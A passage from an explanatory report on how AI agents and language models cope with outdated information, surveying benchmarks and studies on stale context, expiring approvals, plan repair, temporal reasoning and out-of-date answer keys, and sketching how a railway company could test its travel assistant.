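Agents face the same gap, over a shorter time, when they fill in forms. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) simulates a workplace in which a value changes after an agent has seen it and before the agent submits its work. In one task, the location changed while Claude Opus 5 was booking a clinic appointment. When the confirmation page contained no extra information, the model succeeded in none of 16 attempts. When the page included a reminder to verify the location and a link to the record, it followed the link only once and succeeded twice. When the page displayed the new location, it succeeded 15 times.

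In another task, the agent had to approve an insurance claim after the policy's limit changed. Opus 5 looked up the policy again without prompting and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right, and nine when the approval page showed the current policy. The instructions for this task mentioned the policy in force at approval, which may explain why Opus 5 checked in this task but not in the clinic one. The samples are small, but they suggest operators should show the current value on the final page instead of relying on a reminder.

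*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes Concord, a program that records which file each passage in an agent's context came from. When the file changes, Concord corrects the passage or, if the change is large, removes it and makes the agent read the file again. In 40 tasks, the researchers changed a file immediately after the agent had read it. Claude Sonnet 5 then answered 20 of the 40 questions correctly without help, 26 with an alert that the file had changed, 36 with a tool that displayed the changes, and all 40 with Concord.

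Concord works so well partly because it has an exact link from each passage to its source. It would miss a notice on a page the agent had never opened, such as the grid operator's, so an assistant may need both exact links to its sources and watch conditions for everything else.

### What records of real work show

These experiments don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 100 sessions in which coding agents worked for real users. A language model proposed 60 cases in which an agent had relied on information that no longer applied, with a visible consequence such as a failed task or a correction from the user. Of these, 40 remained after a check of the cited passages and their order. They are only candidates, and one session may contain several, so this isn't a 40% failure rate.

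Peng and colleagues also built a program that looks for the records an action depends on before the agent carries it out. It removes or alters one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the program verifies the record or asks the developer. On 150 constructed cases with wrong records, this raised the share of correct results from 38.7% to 93.3%. A ledger could use the same method to find what a decision depends on.

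On GitHub, a site where developers share code, coding agents submit proposed changes called pull requests for a project's maintainers to accept. While a request waits, other people and agents keep changing the project. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, simulated merging 107,026 agent requests that were still open or that maintainers had closed without accepting. In 27.67% of them, the proposed change conflicted with the project's code. The share for all agent requests is probably lower, since the sample excludes merged requests.

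Agents' changes also conflict with each other. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of agent pull requests were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same project. They tested one pair from each of several hundred projects. The two pull requests conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds.

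A conflict here means that two changes touch the same lines, or that one deletes a file the other edits. It doesn't prove that either change is now wrong. Changes can also merge cleanly and still fail together. For example, if one request adds a required input to a function and another calls the function the old way, the merged program fails even though no lines overlap. As with the substation notice, the change that matters is in a different place from the work it affects.

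### When there is little time to decide again

Some decisions go out of date within seconds. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied control systems in which a checker has to approve each action. In five simulators, between 3.4 and 24.7% of approvals that were right when given had become wrong eight steps later. The researchers gave each approval an estimated lifetime:

$$\text{lifetime in steps}=\frac{\text{distance from the limit}}{\text{average recent change per step}}$$

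Suppose a network is allowed to lose at most 10% of its data packets. It is losing 6%, and that figure has been changing by about one percentage point per step. An approval based on that figure lasts four steps, after which the software uses a fallback action. This rule reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8%, though a sudden jump in losses can still exceed the limit before the four steps are over.

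A rule can also achieve a low share by refusing too much. In the one simulator where Shraga and colleagues measured the effect on performance, their rule didn't reduce it, while a simpler rule that ignored recent change did. The main experiment used approvals that were always correct when given, so it doesn't show how the rule would work with a language model as the checker.

Asking the model to decide again isn't always possible, because that also takes time. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), agents that operate a computer screen had to click on a balloon. Starting over with a newer picture of the screen could turn a hit into a miss, because the balloon kept moving during the second round of reasoning. Restarting succeeded 99% of the time when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still. Adjusting the position of the pending click worked better for a moving target, but that doesn't help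 if the agent should no longer click on the balloon at all.

### Repairing a plan without starting over

The ledger tests offer the model two options, but a travel plan has many parts, and one cancellation needn't change them all. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to revise a travel plan after a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. In the first, a language model extracts the traveller's requirements and a solver uses them to make a new plan. In the second, a conventional planning program replaces the failed part, then revises more of the plan only if necessary. In the third, a language model edits the plan directly.

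The tests covered 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with several at once. In 125 of the single-disruption cases, no valid plan existed, and the right response was to recognise this. "Kept" is the share of the original arrangements that survived in successful revisions. The ranges span the results from three language models.

| Method | One disruption: right result | Kept | Several disruptions: right result | Kept |
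|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plan from a solver | 85–97% | 65% | 84–93% | 57% |
| Repair by a planning program | 97% | 93% | 89% | 87% |
| Edits by a language model | 67–89% | 92–93% | 67–76% | 86–87% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the solver did as well as the repair program on single disruptions and slightly better on multiple disruptions, but it replaced far more of the plan. The solver had no instruction to preserve anything, so the extra changes may result more from the setup than from planning afresh in general. The repair program usually took about two seconds, but it ran out of time after five minutes in 12 of the 200 harder cases.

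The researchers told every program what had become unavailable, so the study doesn't test whether an assistant would have found out. Ines needs her assistant to receive the storm notice before she leaves for the station and then to adjust her trip, for which she has a non-refundable train ticket. An assistant that makes a new plan might send her inland on another line, while one that repairs the existing plan would first look for something else for her to do in the harbour town.

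## Testing whether a model keeps up with change

Before the railway company lets its assistant rearrange journeys, it needs evidence that the assistant handles changes correctly. Researchers publish scores on tests of temporal reasoning, the ability to work with dates, durations and the order of events. An assistant needs this ability to tell which of two timetables is newer. But it can put the dates in the right order and still answer from the older timetable, so the company has to know what each test measures.

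### Separating reasoning from memory

A model that already knows the facts in a question may not have to reason about them. *Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Gemini Advanced read a list of Chelsea's football coaches with their dates and correctly named Frank Lampard as the coach before Pochettino. Lampard had two spells in charge, which makes the list easy to misread. When codes such as E2 and E5 replaced the names but the dates stayed the same, the model chose the wrong coach.

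They therefore built a test from invented facts, such as "E11 was the R21 of E23 from 1983 to 1985", which no training text could contain. A program generated 2,800 questions of eight types, and a separate set of 1,850 questions covers date arithmetic. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, which had the best average rank of the five models on both sets.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Find when a relationship started or ended | 97% |
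| Find who held a role in a given year | 71% |
| Find who came immediately before or after someone | 64% |
| List everyone who held a role, in order | 39% |
| Add time to a date or subtract it | 76% |
| Work out the time between two dates | 15% |

The second task is closest to what the travel assistant does when it looks for the refund rule that applied in June. The order of the facts also affected accuracy. GPT-4o got 69% of the invented-fact questions right when the facts were shuffled and 81% when the program grouped them by the person or thing they described and sorted each group by start date. An operator can sort its own records the same way.

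Those results are from the summer of 2024. *PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) tested newer models, with 100 questions for each prompt. One task asks whether somebody who needs 250 days to prepare for an event will be ready if they start on a given date. Claude Opus 4.5 got between 54 and 68% right with five of the prompts, where random guessing would score 50%. With the other three, which asked it to reason step by step, it got every question right. Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 99% with all eight prompts. But when it only had to add 250 days to a date, its score ranged from 24 to 100% depending on the prompt.

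A company should therefore test a model with the prompt it will use in practice. It can also leave the date arithmetic to ordinary code, which adds 250 days correctly every time.

### Finding dates in longer texts

*TIME* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses more realistic material. Its 38,522 questions come from Wikidata (13,848), news articles (19,958) and long conversations (4,716). The 11 tasks range from finding a date to putting several events in order. The table shows scores for OpenAI's o3-mini on a smaller set of questions that people had checked. For the news questions, the model read three articles found by one of three search methods, so the table gives the range of scores across those methods.

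| Task | Wikidata | News | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find when an event happened | 81% | 73–78% | 45% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 93% | 60–63% | 87% |
| Put several events in order | 33% | 24–28% | 10% |

Each score rests on about 30 questions, so one more right answer adds roughly three points.

Dates are harder to find in conversations because people say things like "last Saturday". The model has to find the date of the conversation and count back from it. Memory software must do the same when Ines mentions that she sold her bicycle "last week". If it gets the date wrong, the model may later favour the wrong remark when comparing what she said, even if it compares dates well.

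Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily help with this. On the conversations, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correctly identified which of two events came first in 72% of cases, compared with 48% for the ordinary version. But it scored 18% on finding when an event happened, while the ordinary version scored 31%. Wei and colleagues suggest that such a model can get stuck in long reasoning after it finds the wrong passage.

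### Five abilities in one test

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) addresses stale information more directly. It tests 15 models on five abilities, using facts that change, such as who leads a country or which club an athlete plays for. Each ability has two tasks, and the table gives GPT-4o's score on both.

| Ability | Tasks | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Name the holder of a post on a date, or over a period | 72%, 76% |
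| Awareness | Answer correctly although the supplied text is too new for the question, or too old | 57%, 62% |
| Trustworthiness | Reply "Unknown" when the date is too early for any answer, or in 2050 | 98%, 99% |
| Understanding | Interpret an exact date, or a phrase such as "when Obama was president" | 80%, 75% |
| Reasoning | Put two events in order, or name the holder of a post a given number of days later | 95%, 45% |

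GPT-4o had the highest reported average, 79.4%. That average leaves out the last task, and including it gives 75.9%.

A model can also raise its average by declining to answer. Qwen2.5-7B recalled only 33% of the facts for a given date, but it correctly replied "Unknown" to 96% and 98% of the questions with impossible dates. This put its average slightly above that of Llama 3.1 8B, which recalled 48% of the facts.

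The awareness tasks show how much models rely on dates in the text. When Zhu and colleagues removed the dates from passages too new for the question, the share of GPT-4o's answers that simply repeated the passage rose from 15% to 40%. For the travel assistant, such a passage could be September's refund terms when a customer asks about a ticket she bought in June.

### Whether a high score carries over

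EvolveBench tests both ordering and the handling of old text, so its results can show whether models that do well on one also do well on the other. The last two columns of the table below give the share of questions about the current state that each model answered correctly, first without a passage and then with one describing an earlier state.

| Model | Two events put in order | No passage | Outdated passage |
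|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 71% | 62% |
| Phi-4 | 94% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 69% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 53% | 42% |

Qwen2.5-72B was the best at ordering events, but its score fell the most when it read an outdated passage. Across all 15 models, the score with an outdated passage has a correlation of only 0.22 with the ordering score, compared with 0.60 with recall. This makes sense because the passage contains only the old value, so a model can't give the current one unless its weights hold it.

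The correlation is also low because almost all the models were good at ordering, and scores that barely differ can't predict much. The results still give a company no reason to choose a model for its ordering score.

Comparing dates is only part of handling outdated information. The large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested could compare dates, but they also needed to know when a guideline had ended. A low score on date questions is therefore a useful warning, but a model that scores well may still handle outdated information poorly.

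None of these four studies includes scores for models released in 2026. Newer models have probably improved on the simpler tasks, but it is unclear whether they have also improved at handling outdated text.

### Replaying the past with a model that knows what happened

A company could also test its assistant on real changes from the past. For example, it could give the assistant the documents available in April 2026, tell it that the date is 20 April, and see whether it finds the notice about the South Quay. This works with the current model because its training text ends in January. If the company switches to a model trained on text up to May, that model may name the South Quay without reading the notice, and the company would then learn nothing about how the assistant handles new documents.

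Telling a model to forget what happened after a certain date does not work reliably. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) told models to assume an earlier date, then asked for a company's share price a year after that date or the exact date of an event that had not yet happened by then. They used only questions whose answers the model knew when asked without the earlier date. An answer counted as a leak of later knowledge if it gave the share price to within 3% or the event's date exactly.

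In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of leaks when the prompt gave only the assumed date. The second is the share when the prompt also forbade using later information.

| Model | Share price | Event a week later | Event a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87%, 7% | 67%, 38% | 12%, 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87%, 44% | 60%, 27% | 28%, 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36%, 6% | 97%, 98% | 86%, 72% |

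The ban usually helped, but it did nothing for Gemini on events a week away. A shorter gap led to more leaks, which is a problem for replays because most of them test forecasts of the next few days. GPT-4o's figure for share prices was low partly because its guesses were too poor to match the real price. Its forecasts differed from those of human analysts by about $72 on average without the ban and $491 with it.

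The questions about events describe the event as something that has already happened, as in "What was the exact date when the Costa Concordia cruise ship ran aground", which gives the model evidence that the assumed date is wrong. A replay that uses only documents from the time avoids this problem. The models tested are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at following an instruction to assume a date.

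The company can estimate how much a leak inflates its results. Let $m$ be the share of replayed changes that the model already knows about, and $u$ the share it would get right from the documents alone. If the model always uses what it knows, the observed score is:

$$A=m+(1-m)\,u\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{A-m}{1-m}$$

If a model scores 70% but already knew 40% of the changes, it used the documents to answer only half of the remaining cases correctly. The company can measure $m$, the share of changes the model already knew, by asking about each change with no documents in the context. It is simpler to drop the changes the model already knows, or to test it on changes that are invented or that happened after its training.

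### When the answer key is out of date

A test can also go wrong because its answer key is out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the example of SelfAware, a test set from 2023. One question asks for the most populated country, and the answer key lists China. A model that gives the current answer, India, loses the point.

Researchers examined SelfAware and four other widely used sets of factual questions, the oldest from 2017, and selected the questions whose answers can change. Software searched the web for each question's answer as of July 2025. The researchers then used three measures to compare the responses of eight models with both this answer and the one in the answer key.

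| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Dataset Drift Score | Questions for which the key differs from the current answer |
| Evaluation Misleading Rate | Responses that match the current answer but not the key, so that a right answer is marked wrong |
| Temporal Alignment Gap | Share of responses that match the current answer, minus the share that match the key |

The drift score ranged from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving a current answer on 17 to 24% of the questions, depending on the set. These shares would be much smaller for the complete sets, which also contain questions whose answers don't change.

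Some of the apparent drift is probably error. When people checked a sample of the answers from the web search, only about 90% were right. The 64% mismatch for BoolQ is especially hard to believe, because its questions have yes-or-no answers and even random guesses would match the answer key about half the time. A mismatch that high suggests a problem with the search or the comparison.

An outdated answer key can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the answers to 30 of them have changed. Two models each get 55 of the 70 unchanged questions right but differ on the other 30.

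| | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Current answers to the 30 changed questions | 18 | 6 |
| Old answers to the 30 changed questions | 9 | 20 |
| Score with the old key | 64 | 75 |
| Score with a correct key | 73 | 61 |
| Evaluation Misleading Rate | 18% | 6% |
| Temporal Alignment Gap | +9 points | −14 points |

A company that trusted the old key would pick the older model because it gives outdated answers.

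Outdated documents in a test have a similar effect. BoolQ includes a passage with each question, and a model that follows an old passage tends to agree with the old answer key. When Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the passages, its alignment gap went from +2.7 to −12.2 points. The model then scores higher for making the mistake that the company wants to find.

### Writing a test for one assistant

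None of these tests covers the railway company's own prompt, tools and documents, so the company needs its own test. A useful test includes questions about the same fact in several situations, because a model can get one answer right for many reasons. On Thursday evening, the railway moved Ines's train from 09:40 to 09:25. The table shows five versions of a question about that train.

| Version | What the assistant can read | Question | Passing answer |
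|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Thursday's timetable | When does my train leave on Saturday? | 09:40 |
| After the change | Thursday's and Friday's timetables | The same | 09:25 |
| Snapshot | Only the current departure time | The same | 09:25 |
| Old assumption | Both timetables | I'm catching the 09:40 on Saturday. When will I arrive? | Corrects the time to 09:25 and gives the new arrival time |
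| Nothing relevant changed | Thursday's timetable and a notice about another line | When does my train leave on Saturday? | 09:40, with no needless warning |

The first version tests whether the assistant could answer the question before anything changed. If the assistant also fails when given a snapshot, it has trouble with the question itself rather than the update. The last version identifies an assistant that changes its answer whenever it reads about a change. The questions should be open-ended, because models find the current value more easily when it is listed as an option.

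For every wrong answer, the company should record which value the assistant gave. The value is more informative if each source contains a different old one. Suppose the training text has last year's departure at 09:50, a stored note has 09:35, and Thursday's timetable has 09:40. An assistant that answers "09:35" has probably used the stored note, so the company should repair the memory software before considering a different model. Ordinary code can sort most answers by searching for these times. It can't determine whether a reply corrected Ines's assumption, so a person should read those replies, or at least check a sample if another model grades them.

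Testers should put each question to the complete assistant, with the search tools and stored notes that customers get. Repeating the test with only the model and the documents helps locate faults. If the model answers correctly in this second test but the complete assistant doesn't, the fault is probably in the software around the model.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose the company writes these five versions for 50 different changes and tries two assistants. The numbers are invented.

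| Version | Assistant A, right of 50 | Assistant B, right of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 48 | 47 |
| After the change | 44 | 36 |
| Snapshot | 49 | 47 |
| Old assumption | 38 | 24 |
| Nothing relevant changed | 22 | 46 |
| Total of 250 | 201 | 200 |

The assistants' totals are almost equal, but their errors are opposite. A usually detects changes but also revises more than half of the answers that should stay the same, while B often keeps an old value. Without the last version, A would lead 179 to 154.

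To compare them fairly, the company can calculate two rates. The revision rate $R$ is the share of right answers in the two versions that require a new value from mixed information, "after the change" and "old assumption". It is 82 of 100 for A and 60 of 100 for B. The keeping rate $K$ is the share of right answers when nothing relevant changed, which is 44% for A and 92% for B. If a share $\pi$ of customers' questions concerns something that has changed, the expected accuracy is:

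$$\text{accuracy}=\pi R+(1-\pi)K$$

If changes affected 5% of the questions, A would be right 46% of the time and B 90%. A is the better choice only when changes affect more than 69% of the questions. The test probably makes A look worse than it is, because every unchanged case includes a notice about some other change, and most real conversations don't. The company should add cases with no notice and give more weight to serious mistakes, since a missed ferry is worse for Ines than an unnecessary warning.

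The other results suggest how to improve B. It got 47 answers right with a snapshot but only 36 when it had both timetables. If 9 of its 14 wrong answers after a change gave the time from Thursday's timetable, replacing that timetable with the new one should correct most of those 9.

Fifty changes are enough to reveal large differences but not small ones. Because both assistants answer the same questions, the company should look at the cases that only one of them got right. Suppose only A was right after the change in 10 cases, and only B in 2. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. A split of 7 to 5 would be very little evidence that A is better. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so the company should run each assistant several times and count all the runs for one change as a single case.

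### Giving every answer an expiry date

The company also has to stop its own answer key from going out of date. Each answer needs the period for which it is true, the source, the date somebody last checked it, and a date after which the test may not use it without another check. For the train, the entry could read:

```
Question:      When does my train leave on Saturday 19 September 2026?
Answer:        09:25
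True from:     17 September 2026, 20:00
Old values:    09:40 (Thursday's timetable), 09:35 (stored note),
               09:50 (training text)
Source:        Railway timetable, last checked 18 September, 17:00
Expires:       18 September, 18:00, if the assistant uses live data
```

When an answer in the answer key expires depends on how the test works. If the assistant looks up live data, a timetable answer can become wrong whenever the timetable changes, while an answer about who built the lighthouse can stay for years. With changes every 30 days on average, about 10 of 50 timetable answers would be wrong after a week. The test program should therefore fetch the correct answers just before each run and leave out any question whose answer has expired.

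If a test question comes with saved documents and a fixed date, its correct answer never changes, because the question is about what those documents supported at that time. But a later model may have learned about the real changes during training and could answer without using the documents. Whenever the company changes models, it should first ask the new model every question without the documents and replace the questions it can already answer.
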